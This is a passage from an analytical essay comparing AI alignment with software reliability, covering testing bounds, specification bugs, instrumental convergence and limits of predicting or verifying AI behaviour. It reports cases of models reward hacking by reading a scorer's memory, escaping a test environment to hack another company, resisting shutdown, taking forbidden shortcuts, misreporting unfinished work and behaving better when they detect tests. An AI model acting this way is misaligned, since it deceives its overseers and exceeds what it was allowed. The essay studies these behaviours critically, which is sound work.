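Littlewood and Strigini say such forecasts are often accurate for modest reliability targets, provided that the test inputs resemble those in real use. But each further gain in reliability takes more testing. In tests of one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th, while total testing time rose from 6,380 units to 74,364. Nearly twelve times as much testing produced less than four times the reliability, because testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures early and leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

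Repairs are uncertain too, which weakens Manheim's contrast between rewriting a faulty line and retraining a model. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini think the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time. *Alignment as an Evaluation Problem*, a post by a software tester at a large technology company, describes the same difficulty in large systems that contained no language models. Apparent fixes broke other parts, and nobody could model the internals well enough, so the testers had to treat the system as a black box. Manheim is still right that source code helps. The Ariane board traced an explosion to one conversion in about five weeks, and tracing a failure through billions of parameters would be much harder.

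### What failure-free testing can establish

Suppose a program passes n independent tests, each with the same probability p of failure. The probability of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence. For small p, that rate is p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as one in a thousand.

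The same reasoning applies to running time. After T hours without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/T per hour. Civil aviation has a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, although Littlewood and Strigini note that the official requirement excluded software faults. They calculate that even a system that just met the target would have about a 10 percent chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

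To demonstrate this rate by testing alone, engineers would need 3/T to be no more than 10⁻⁹, so T would have to be 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would take about 340 years. If one of them failed, the engineers would have to remove the fault and test again. Littlewood and Wright studied how long the next test should be.

Reliability growth models don't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli set a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights for a program that receives ten inputs a second, which allows a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On their fitted line, the program reaches this level after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would take 340,000 years to appear.

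Redundancy helps less than one might hope, because separately written programs can share weaknesses, as can AI models trained on similar data. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly.

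A mathematical proof can show, without any testing, that a program meets a formal specification. *The Specification Spectrum* objects that the specification must then be precise, and that it may be harder to write than the program. A proof would probably not have saved Ariane 5, because its specification required the shutdown and left out the trajectory.

These limits are most severe for the most dangerous applications. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. If one failure in a thousand uses is acceptable, a few thousand representative tests are enough. But when a failure could bring down an aircraft, engineers cannot show by testing alone that a program is reliable enough, even if it is hand-written. They also have to rely on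 things such as simple designs and small changes to systems they already trust. Aircraft engineers have worked for decades without being able to test every situation, so this difficulty alone does not make AI different.

### Misalignments as specification bugs

Yoav Hollander helped create a method that became standard for testing computer chips, and later founded Foretellix, which helps companies test self-driving vehicles. In a July 2026 Foretellix post, *When is misalignment just a bug?*, he argues that many alignment failures have the same engineering structure as bugs, and that testers can find and fix them, often by improving the specification.

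In *Spec bugs*, Hollander (2025) defines a specification bug as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". His favorite example is a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a wheelchair user trying to get from a street crossing onto the sidewalk. Apparently nobody had considered that a robot doing nothing could be unsafe. Hollander thinks such bugs are obvious after discovery but impossible to list beforehand, and he counts the Ariane 5 failure as one that came from reusing old software. As with the Edinburgh manhole, whether the event was foreseeable depends largely on how it is described. Few people would have predicted that a motionless robot would trap someone in the road, but it is easy to foresee a robot getting in a pedestrian's way.

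His method, coverage-driven verification, is a systematic search for situations that nobody thought to test. Testers choose the dimensions along which situations vary, such as weather, road type and the behavior of other drivers, and divide the combinations into "buckets". A program then generates situations at random, which is the easiest way to add variety according to Foretellix's *Verification, coverage and maximization* (2016). It runs the system in simulation and checks what it does. The testers count how often each bucket came up and how often the system failed in it. They add tests for buckets that rarely came up, add a dimension when a failure reveals one they had missed, and repeat the process.

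The testers try to cover every pair of values rather than every combination. Six dimensions with five values each have 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs of values from different dimensions, and a single test covers 15 of those pairs. Testers of the navigation app could have found its flaw this way if they had varied the number of collisions on a road.

Hollander's earlier post *Coverage-Driven Alignment* proposes a similar map for AI models, with dimensions such as the type of temptation and the role the model plays. In an invented example, an AI chief executive tempted by profit fails 0.5 percent of its tests but has completed only 23 percent of those planned. An AI researcher tempted by reputation fails 5.2 percent and has completed nearly all of its planned tests. A developer who saw only an overall failure rate would miss both the researcher's weakness and the lack of evidence about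 the executive.

To show how far the comparison with bugs extends, Hollander's July post for Foretellix imagines a medical AI that diagnoses patients, manages treatment and calls in a doctor when necessary. It could fail in six ways:

- **Reward misspecification:** It marks borderline symptoms as resolved because this raises its reward and nobody told it not to. The developers can add the missing requirement.
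- **Goal misgeneralization:** It is careful when a doctor is present and cuts corners otherwise. In training, the severe cases were usually the ones with a doctor present, so it learned to respond to the doctor and not to the severity. Severe cases with no doctor would expose the mistake and help to correct it.
- **Motivated reasoning:** It prescribes an overpriced treatment because its reward favors this, and sincerely gives a plausible medical reason.
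- **Knowing reward-satisfaction:** It cuts corners although it knows that this is bad care and its written principles forbid it. It does not hide what it does, so testers can measure it.
- **Partial hiding:** It conceals its shortcuts where it expects a check. Random tests of unusual situations can still catch it elsewhere.
- **Strategic deception:** It has a hidden objective and adapts its behavior to the testing itself. Hollander does not regard this as a bug.

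The symptoms wrongly marked as resolved and the careless treatment without a doctor support Hollander's argument well. Knowingly breaking a written rule is harder to call a specification bug, since the specification already covers it. He can still call it "bug-like" because testing can reveal it, but then the word covers nearly every failure a tester can find.

Hollander's own evidence raises the same doubt. When he compared these six categories with Anthropic's published report on its Fable 5 model, he found no clean example of the two simplest, perhaps because developers remove such failures before release. In the prominent cases, the model knew that an action was undesired and took it anyway. In one business simulation, it refused in writing to join a price-fixing scheme while privately planning to match the cartel's prices. Hollander calls the comparison very tentative, but it suggests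 that the failures that remain in advanced models may have less in common with the delivery robot than his argument implies.

The share of misalignments that are bugs also depends on how broadly people use the word "misaligned." Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* applies it to systems that oversell their work, play down problems, or stop early and claim to have finished. Testers can count these failures much as they count others, so Hollander's methods have a good chance of helping with them, whatever their cause.

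### The OpenAI incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that models had left a test environment and broken into another company's systems to get the answers to the test. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards reduced. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz treated the incident mainly as a case of misalignment. Hollander agreed that the behavior was misaligned, which he saw as an excessive drive to complete the task. But he thought the lesson about containment was just as important, and he wanted testers to add this kind of overreach to their coverage maps.

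Hollander had better evidence of a testing gap in another incident that OpenAI reported at about the same time. The company had told a model to post its results only on an internal channel, but the task's instructions were to publish them, and the model did. OpenAI's written rules for its models already covered such conflicts. In the company's public test suite, Hollander found 47 prompts for the general rule about whose instructions take priority, but none for the clause that would have settled this case. OpenAI says it also runs internal tests of how its models act as agents. Someone who had compared the rules with the public tests could have foreseen this kind of failure.

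Misalignment and a gap in testing can both be part of the explanation. The gap helps explain why nobody caught the behavior earlier, but not why the models behaved that way. Ariane's software failed on a value that nobody had tested. The models that left the test environment had to find a route out, so if developers block that route, a capable model may find another. In Foretellix's *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"* (August 2026), Hollander compared the growing list of incidents to a series of ever more worrying "Oops!" moments. He proposed a loop in which developers rewind, fix and check before they proceed.

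Hollander accepts that his approach stops working when a system adapts strategically to the tests. Ordinarily, when testers stop finding new bugs, either the remaining risk is acceptable or their methods can't find the bugs that remain. He warns in a post for Foretellix that a highly capable AI may instead be managing what the testers see. The 3/n bound would then not apply, because it assumes that a system fails as often in use as in testing.

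## The case that the line lies in what a system aims at

A third view is that the argument about surprise concerns the wrong property. On this view, alignment concerns only whether a system pursues what people want, which is a separate question from whether they can predict it. Wiener came close to this in 1960 when he told people to check the purpose they put into a machine, although he argued from the limits of foresight. Hollander also comes close when he declines to call strategic deception a bug.

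### Four systems

If the two properties are independent, there should be systems of every combination.

| | Pursues nothing its makers would object to | Pursues something its makers did not intend |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable** | A pocket calculator | A model that reliably games its grader |
| **Unpredictable** | A random number generator | A capable agent with unintended aims |

Anyone who does the sum by hand can foresee a calculator's answer. If a key sticks, the owner gets wrong totals, and repairing the key fixes the problem.

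A system can be unpredictable and still have nothing to align, as a fair die shows. Even the best forecaster can guess the next throw correctly only one time in six, however many throws they have studied. Letting a die control the valves of a chemical plant would make the plant dangerous, but the remedy would be to disconnect the die, since it has no aims to improve.

The model that games its grader is the most instructive of the four, and METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 programming and research tasks that a program scored. One task asked for a fast program to run on a graphics processor. o3's code searched the scorer's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so the code appeared to finish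 almost instantly. On one research task, METR found such gaming in every run. Across a broader set of tasks the rate was 0.7 percent, perhaps because o3 could not see the whole scoring function there.

Anyone with these results could predict where o3 would cheat, but being able to predict the cheating did not prevent it. Adding an instruction not to cheat had almost no effect, and when METR presented one task as help for scientists whose research had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. When asked whether its plan for the graphics program fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all 10 times. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a post by a participant in an AI safety course, reports cheating in 10 of 10 runs on a similar task. That fell to 3 of 10 after the participant added what the post calls a more situational instruction.

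A defender of the foresight view can point out that METR had tried to make its tasks robust to cheating and had missed these openings. But even if everyone could now predict the cheating in detail, the model would be no better aligned. So it seems that a system can need alignment even when its developers can foresee what it will do.

The models that left OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 are the closest real example of a capable agent with unintended aims. Nobody could have listed their moves in advance. Vingean uncertainty, in which people can predict the outcome but not the moves, was reassuring with Deep Blue because its aim was harmless, but if an agent's aim is bad, people should fear the outcome they can predict.

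The table's four examples show that predictability and alignment can vary independently, but not how often they do. "Predictable" also means different things across the table. We can foresee a calculator's individual outputs, but with o3 we can foresee the kind of failure and its rate on a given task, not the exact trick. A die's rates are easier to forecast than o3's.

### Harm from optimization and harm from drift

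A view based on aims has to exclude harms that no aim produced. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, try to draw that boundary. They imagine a company that releases millions of robot cars and improves their driving on real roads through reinforcement learning, with this reward:

R = c₁·(safety) + c₂·(usefulness) + c₃·(comfort)

The safety term is −1 if there is an accident and 0 otherwise. The usefulness term penalizes driving below the legal speed, the comfort term penalizes jerky movement, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are weights. One day all the cars stop, the confused passengers get out, and the cars lock their doors and drive away empty at exactly the legal speed. This earns nearly the highest possible reward because the formula has no term for carrying passengers.

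Now suppose that the company gets the reward right and the cars work as intended. Professional drivers lose their jobs, and social unrest follows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the empty cars a *strategic* misalignment, because the optimization itself changed the world in a way that raised the reward. They call the unrest *agnostic*, because it arose later through chaotic drift, or a butterfly effect, and did not raise the reward. They also give as examples of drift the methane from cattle, the climate effects of the combustion engine, and the binge viewing that emerged after Netflix refined its recommendations.

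They then show what happens if a definition of alignment ignores this difference. A verifier marks every possible sequence of events as acceptable or catastrophic. A reward function counts as aligned if every policy that comes within ε of the maximum reward leads to acceptable sequences with probability at least 1 − δ. On their reading, the earlier literature sets both ε and δ to zero, so no optimal policy may lead to catastrophe. The well-behaved cars fail this test, as would almost any technology that changes society. They object that "a theory that cannot place boundaries to its domain is inevitably vacuous".

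Under their own definition, a learner is non-strategic if its policy leads to acceptable sequences in a simulator, and any harm that arises only in the real world counts as drift or malicious use. They prove that systems that learn from a fixed dataset are non-strategic. For instance, a spam filter's guess about one email does not affect which email it receives next in training.

The proof holds largely by construction, because the verifier examines only the examples, never the system's answers. The proof covers less of today's AI than it did in 2020, since developers now commonly follow next-token prediction with reinforcement learning. The paper calls reinforcement learning in the real world unsafe, and accepts it in a simulator only if a person watching can recognize a bad sequence. Some systems are hard to classify. For example, a company may keep retraining a recommender on viewing habits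 that its earlier recommendations helped form, so that learning from data gradually becomes a way of acting on the viewers.

This account still involves foresight, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say an alignment problem occurs when the optimizer finds an "edge" in the space of solutions that the designer did not anticipate. But their distinction shows that not every unforeseen harm is an alignment problem. Ariane 5 had no alignment problem by this standard, because its guidance software was not searching for ways to raise a score. The navigation app did optimize its routes, but the jam on the county road did not improve them, so the jam looks more like drift.

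### A forecast made before such systems existed

If a system's aims are what matter, knowing something about them should help people predict its behavior. The best-known prediction of this kind comes from the computer scientist Omohundro (2007), who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

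Omohundro's example, from *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It chooses whichever actions are most likely to achieve that goal. Because it can't play chess when switched off, it will rate almost any other outcome higher and act to prevent the shutdown. For similar reasons, it will copy itself to other machines, acquire resources and protect its goal from changes. The argument requires only that the robot have a goal and enough ability to work out what serves it, however engineers build it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining the argument to friends, while very smart adults kept disputing it.

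*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. Bostrom argues that some intermediate goals raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, acquiring resources, keeping one's final goals intact, thinking better and developing better technology. The philosopher Gallow reads him as advising humility about what a superintelligence will want, but not about the means it will use to get it.

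Bostrom presents the thesis as a way to predict the behavior of agents whose final goals are unknown. He thinks it becomes more useful as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize what would help it. He adds that its specific actions may still be hard to predict, since it might pursue these intermediate goals in ways that would not occur to us. If the thesis is right, researchers foresaw one of the most worrying things an AI system could do before anyone had built a system able to do it, which is a problem for the view that alignment is needed only when a system's behavior can't be foreseen.

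The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the inference has gaps. Staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole, which might include respect for what people want. A catastrophe for humanity would also defeat many of the goals an agent might have. Concluding that agents would resist shutdown even then requires further premises about what their goals are and how much each one matters. This is a good objection to treating the thesis as a proof of disaster, but it is less effective against the weaker claim that the tendency exists and that designers have to counteract it.

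Thorstad is also cautious about the experiments. In the most comprehensive one, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. A plain instruction to accept shutdown cut this to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared, so much of it may have come from unclear instructions.

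In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) designed a test that avoids some of these problems. They gave ten models seven kinds of office work, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or disabling a shutdown control. They varied the conditions one at a time. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

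Shortcuts rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210 when the official procedure could not succeed. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it served no purpose than if it was useful. Telling them that the task was critical made no difference. In one blocked task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team to cover a shortfall, while GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished.

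So usefulness does seem to drive the behavior, as Omohundro and Bostrom expected. But every model was working on an assigned task, so the results reveal little about a wide range of final goals, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that behavior alone does not confirm the thesis. The models that never took the shortcut don't refute it either, because they may not be capable enough or their developers may have counteracted the tendency. Omohundro's definition allows for both possibilities, which makes the thesis difficult to test.

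### Systems that model their testers

A system's aims can also affect how reliable its test results are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the equivalent of the 3/n rule for trained systems whose behavior a person checks in a simulator. Both results assume that the tests are a fair sample of the behavior people care about.

Tests of ordinary software can also fail to represent real use, as Ariane's did, but Ariane's fault did not depend on whether anyone was looking for it. If a system can detect tests and adjusts its behavior during them, even well-designed tests may not show how it behaves in real use.

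Suppose a system misbehaves once in 100 uses, but recognizes 99 percent of tests as tests and behaves well in all of those. Testers will see it fail about once in 10,000 tests. Its chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74 percent. If it passes them all, the testers would conclude with 95 percent confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000 uses, when the true rate is ten times as high. More tests of the same kind would only bring their estimate closer to one in 10,000.

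This can happen without the system plotting anything. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies models that do whatever they believe is rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like one that follows the developers' intentions. Both earn the same reward, so good scores cannot distinguish them, and training does not favor the one that follows intentions.

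To separate them, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They took saved versions of o3 from a training run that included no safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents that reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. For a version from late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87 percent of the time, and the other copy did so 9 percent of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

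The researchers did not state the grader's preference in the prompt, though that would have been simpler. Models sometimes recognized such prompts as tests and picked the answer they expected the evaluators to reward, which is the behavior the researchers were trying to measure.

### Seeking to appear successful

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described a related pattern in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and called it *apparent-success-seeking*. The models tried to appear to have done well, sometimes at the expense of doing well. In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that its operations could run concurrently and stop partway. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. In its report, it said it had kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt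 asked directly whether it had made the change, it said it had not.

Greenblatt found such behavior mostly on large, difficult tasks whose results a program cannot easily check, and suspects that graders had rewarded such work for looking complete. If so, the problem should be worst where checking is weakest and should fade first where companies can measure it. Greenblatt gave a 70 percent chance that it would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, and a 45 percent chance that it would virtually disappear, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks where human experts often disagree about what counts as good work.

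Greenblatt mostly reported personal experience from unusually demanding use. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) draws on broader evidence, including published reports, incidents that companies disclosed privately, and cheating in METR's own evaluations. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or appear to complete it. Together with the o3 results from a year earlier, this is fairly strong evidence that we can predict at least where one kind of misalignment tends to occur.

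It is less clear that the models have an aim in Omohundro's sense. Greenblatt doubts that they have coherent misaligned goals or sabotage their work on purpose, and suspects that they have a jumble of habits that scored well in training. In many cases, Greenblatt could not tell misalignment from lack of ability. Anyone who draws the line at aims must either count such a jumble as an aim or give up one of the best current examples. Counting it as an aim seems reasonable, because the habits push in a consistent direction that the developers did not intend, but then the line is no sharper than the one based on foresight.

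### Inferring aims from behavior

The main reply to the third view is that nobody can read a trained model's aims directly. Developers know what they trained a model for, but unlike a calculator's designers, who decided what it is for, they have to infer from the model's behavior what it learned to pursue. Several answers may fit that behavior equally well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares AIs that seek reward over a whole task with AIs that seek a return on each action. The two types behave alike and are equally useful in typical cases, but the post predicts that the second would be less likely to try to take power from people.

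Someone who can't tell which of these aims a model has also can't be sure what it will do in untried situations. On this reply, unforeseeable behavior is a symptom of the problem of aims. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* makes a similar argument.

The reply is right about the evidence, but the two properties are still different. METR inferred o3's habit of cheating from its behavior and could then predict it, but the habit still needed correcting. An inferred aim can also support predictions beyond the cases that suggested it. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Changing its beliefs about what the grader preferred shifted its behavior toward that preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Knowing that the model had learned to cheat would have helped a forecaster anticipate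 this.

The method requires researchers to decide in advance which preferences to set against each other, and this limitation favors the reply. If a model's aims had nothing to do with the grader or the developers, both copies might behave the same way, and the researchers would learn very little about what those aims were.

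## Whether a more capable system can be predicted at all

People infer a system's aims from its behavior to help predict what it will do next. Some writers argue from general principles that this cannot work once a system is intelligent enough. If they are right, no amount of research will make such a system's behavior foreseeable.

### Vinge's principle

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a person with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor told him that he couldn't write it, and that nobody else could either. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states the difficulty as a general rule: in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The argument for chess goes like this:

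1. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the moves you predicted.
2. You cannot play as well as Deep Blue.
3. Therefore, you cannot predict its move in every position.

The argument is valid, but it still allows a lot of prediction. You might guess most of Deep Blue's moves, including all the obvious recaptures, and still lose because of the few you missed.

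The rule also assumes that the predictor has no help from a machine. One reader of the entry asked whether a person could do Deep Blue's calculations on paper. A person could in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Working nonstop at one position a second, a person would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its play. Another Deep Blue could do it about as fast as the first. The rule therefore describes a limit on what people can predict with a given amount of time and equipment.

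In tic-tac-toe, anyone who knows the basic strategies can draw against the best possible opponent. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that this is true only inside the game. A machine that could turn its own circuits into a radio might pay a bystander to punch the other player.

Someone who can't predict Deep Blue's moves can still foresee that it will win, which is the Vingean uncertainty mentioned earlier. Suppose a spectator gives each of Deep Blue's 20 legal moves a 5 percent chance. The spectator would make the same forecast for a player who picks one of the 20 at random, but should expect Deep Blue to win and the random player to lose to almost anybody. An odd move is also probably better than it looks if Deep Blue made it, and probably bad if the random player did.

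A spectator can expect Deep Blue to win because its programmers wrote a procedure that searches for winning moves. Developers of a trained model have to infer its aims, so they have less reason to be confident about the outcome.

An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* if people cannot think of all the strategies it might use. It is strongly uncontainable if they would not recognize a winning strategy even if they saw it beforehand, because it depends on facts they don't know. Arbital's example is a sketch of an air conditioner shown to someone in the 11th century. They would understand cooling a house by piping cool river water through it, but they would have no way to know that the machine in the sketch could also cool the house.

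An agent does not have to be smarter than people to surprise them. It may be less competent overall but search a part of the space of options that people handle badly. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. Greater intelligence is therefore one of several sources of unpredictability.

### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) tried to turn Vinge's idea into a proof that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" a superintelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, he argues, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

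The argument's weak step is the inference that anyone who can make the same decisions as a system must be as smart as it is. A child can predict a chess program's moves by running an identical copy on a phone and still be a poor player. If we count the phone as part of the predictor, the predictor is as good at chess as the program, but this is not a contradiction, because the definition compares the system only with people. Someone who takes a year to work out what the system decided in a second has not matched its intelligence either. However, a copy predicts the original reliably only if it receives the same inputs, which is easy to arrange in chess but hard on the open internet, and a copy of a dangerous system may also be dangerous to run.

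Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that a person will mispredict some of the system's decisions. The journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* reflects this limit in its subtitle, "On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent". Yampolskiy also says that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible. People may therefore still be able to forecast how often a behavior will occur and what kinds of failure to expect.

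As Bostrom and Yudkowsky noted, a system's safety may be predictable even when its specific actions are not, so Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility" doesn't follow. If a chess program chooses only from a list of legal moves, I can be certain that its next move will be legal without knowing which move it will play.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a general method in which a judge program inspects each output of a model, and the system returns a harmless default answer if the judge rejects it. The system's outputs will then always satisfy the judge, whatever the model does, provided that the model always finishes its calculation. Melo and colleagues say the hard part is writing a judge that captures what people want. For an assistant that gives medical advice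 or moves money, that may be nearly as hard as the original problem.

Yampolskiy's literature review includes several things that people might still foresee. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and thought its makers' values would reveal much about what it did there. Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics exclude some futures. Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Running some of these grids is the only way to find out exactly what they will do, but the researchers could predict their large-scale behavior by ignoring small details.

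Some writers who share Yampolskiy's conclusion still want a better argument for it. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, a forum post, describes the existing arguments as "brief and rather informal" and criticizes them for having no connection to current machine learning.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Writers on AI often cite proofs from computer science that there are limits to predicting what programs will do. The oldest concerns the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly in every case.

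To prove this, suppose someone had written a checker that always correctly predicts whether a program stops or loops forever. We could then write a second program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "loops". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can always be right.

*Rice's theorem* (1953) extends the result to any non-trivial property of a program's behavior, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide such a property for every program. The theorem does not cover facts about how a program is written, such as whether it has more than 100 lines, which anyone can check. But Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that safety is about what a system does, so the theorem applies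 to it.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies the halting problem to harm. Given any program T and input I, one can write a new program that first runs T on I and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if T stops. A procedure that could always tell whether a program would harm people could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

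The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is correct, but it rules out only a procedure that works for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes this objection. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people have still proved Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, engineers routinely predict some consequences of running a specific piece of code, and writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. In his later paper, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy accepts that the proof holds "only for arbitrary programs".

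An example from Alfonseca and colleagues illustrates the difference. A busy beaver is a program that writes as many symbols before stopping as any program of its size can. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. In 2016, about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved because nobody had proved that they ran forever. In 2024, an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is still undecidable, but people solved the cases they cared about one at a time.

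Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They say that formal verification works only for very restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, while a superintelligence would have to be able to run any program and take the state of the world as its input. But a system that can run any program may still be unable to do some kinds of harm. For example, we can be sure that a computer with no network connection will not send an email, even though it can simulate any program that fits in its memory.

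These proofs hold regardless of how a program was made, so they apply to a payroll program written by hand as well as to a network produced by training. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of ordinary programs without any formal guarantee of safety. The theorems therefore can't explain why AI needs alignment and payroll programs do not.

### Finite systems that are too large to check

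In one respect, the theorems apply less well to a trained model than to ordinary code. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token and accepts only a limited amount of text. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) describes a model with fixed parameters as a total function, one that gives an answer for every input, and notes that the number of possible inputs is finite. Melo and colleagues conclude that whether any neural network with L-bit inputs satisfies a given judge is decidable, because somebody could run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and inspect every answer.

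Nobody could ever finish this check. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The number of different prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens is

(10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

A computer that had checked a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

But ordinary software has this problem too. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸, which is also more than that computer could have checked. Programmers trust the routine anyway, because they can read it and give one argument that covers every pair of numbers.

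Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a pair of tiny networks that shows what happens when such an argument is hard to find. Both take two numbers, pass them through three neurons and return one number. In one network the weights are all 1, −1 or 0, and a line of algebra shows that it always returns the larger input:

max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂ = max(x₁, x₂)

The other network has the same structure but weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. Anyone who saw only these results would guess that it returns roughly the larger number. But for −5 and −3, all three neurons output zero and the network returns 0.07 instead of roughly −3. This network is small enough that a person can find the error with a pencil. In a model with billions of parameters, a similar error could go unnoticed for years.

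Programs can do some of this checking automatically, without trying every input. Bollig says that neural networks follow precise instructions, as programs do, and can in principle be formally verified. The property being checked has to be precise, though. Engineers can check whether a small change to a picture changes the network's answer, but they can't verify in this way that it recognizes dogs correctly, because nobody can write down exactly which pictures show a dog.

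Even a precise question about a network's behavior can be very hard to answer. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) examines whether, in networks with only four neurons in each layer, any input in one region leads to an output in another, such as a forbidden region. This problem is NP-complete, which means a bad input is easy to confirm once found, but every known method of finding one can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

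They then let the network's output become its next input, again and again. The question remains decidable if the number of rounds is limited, though it becomes far harder when the limit is a huge number that takes only a few digits to write. The question is undecidable if there is no limit.

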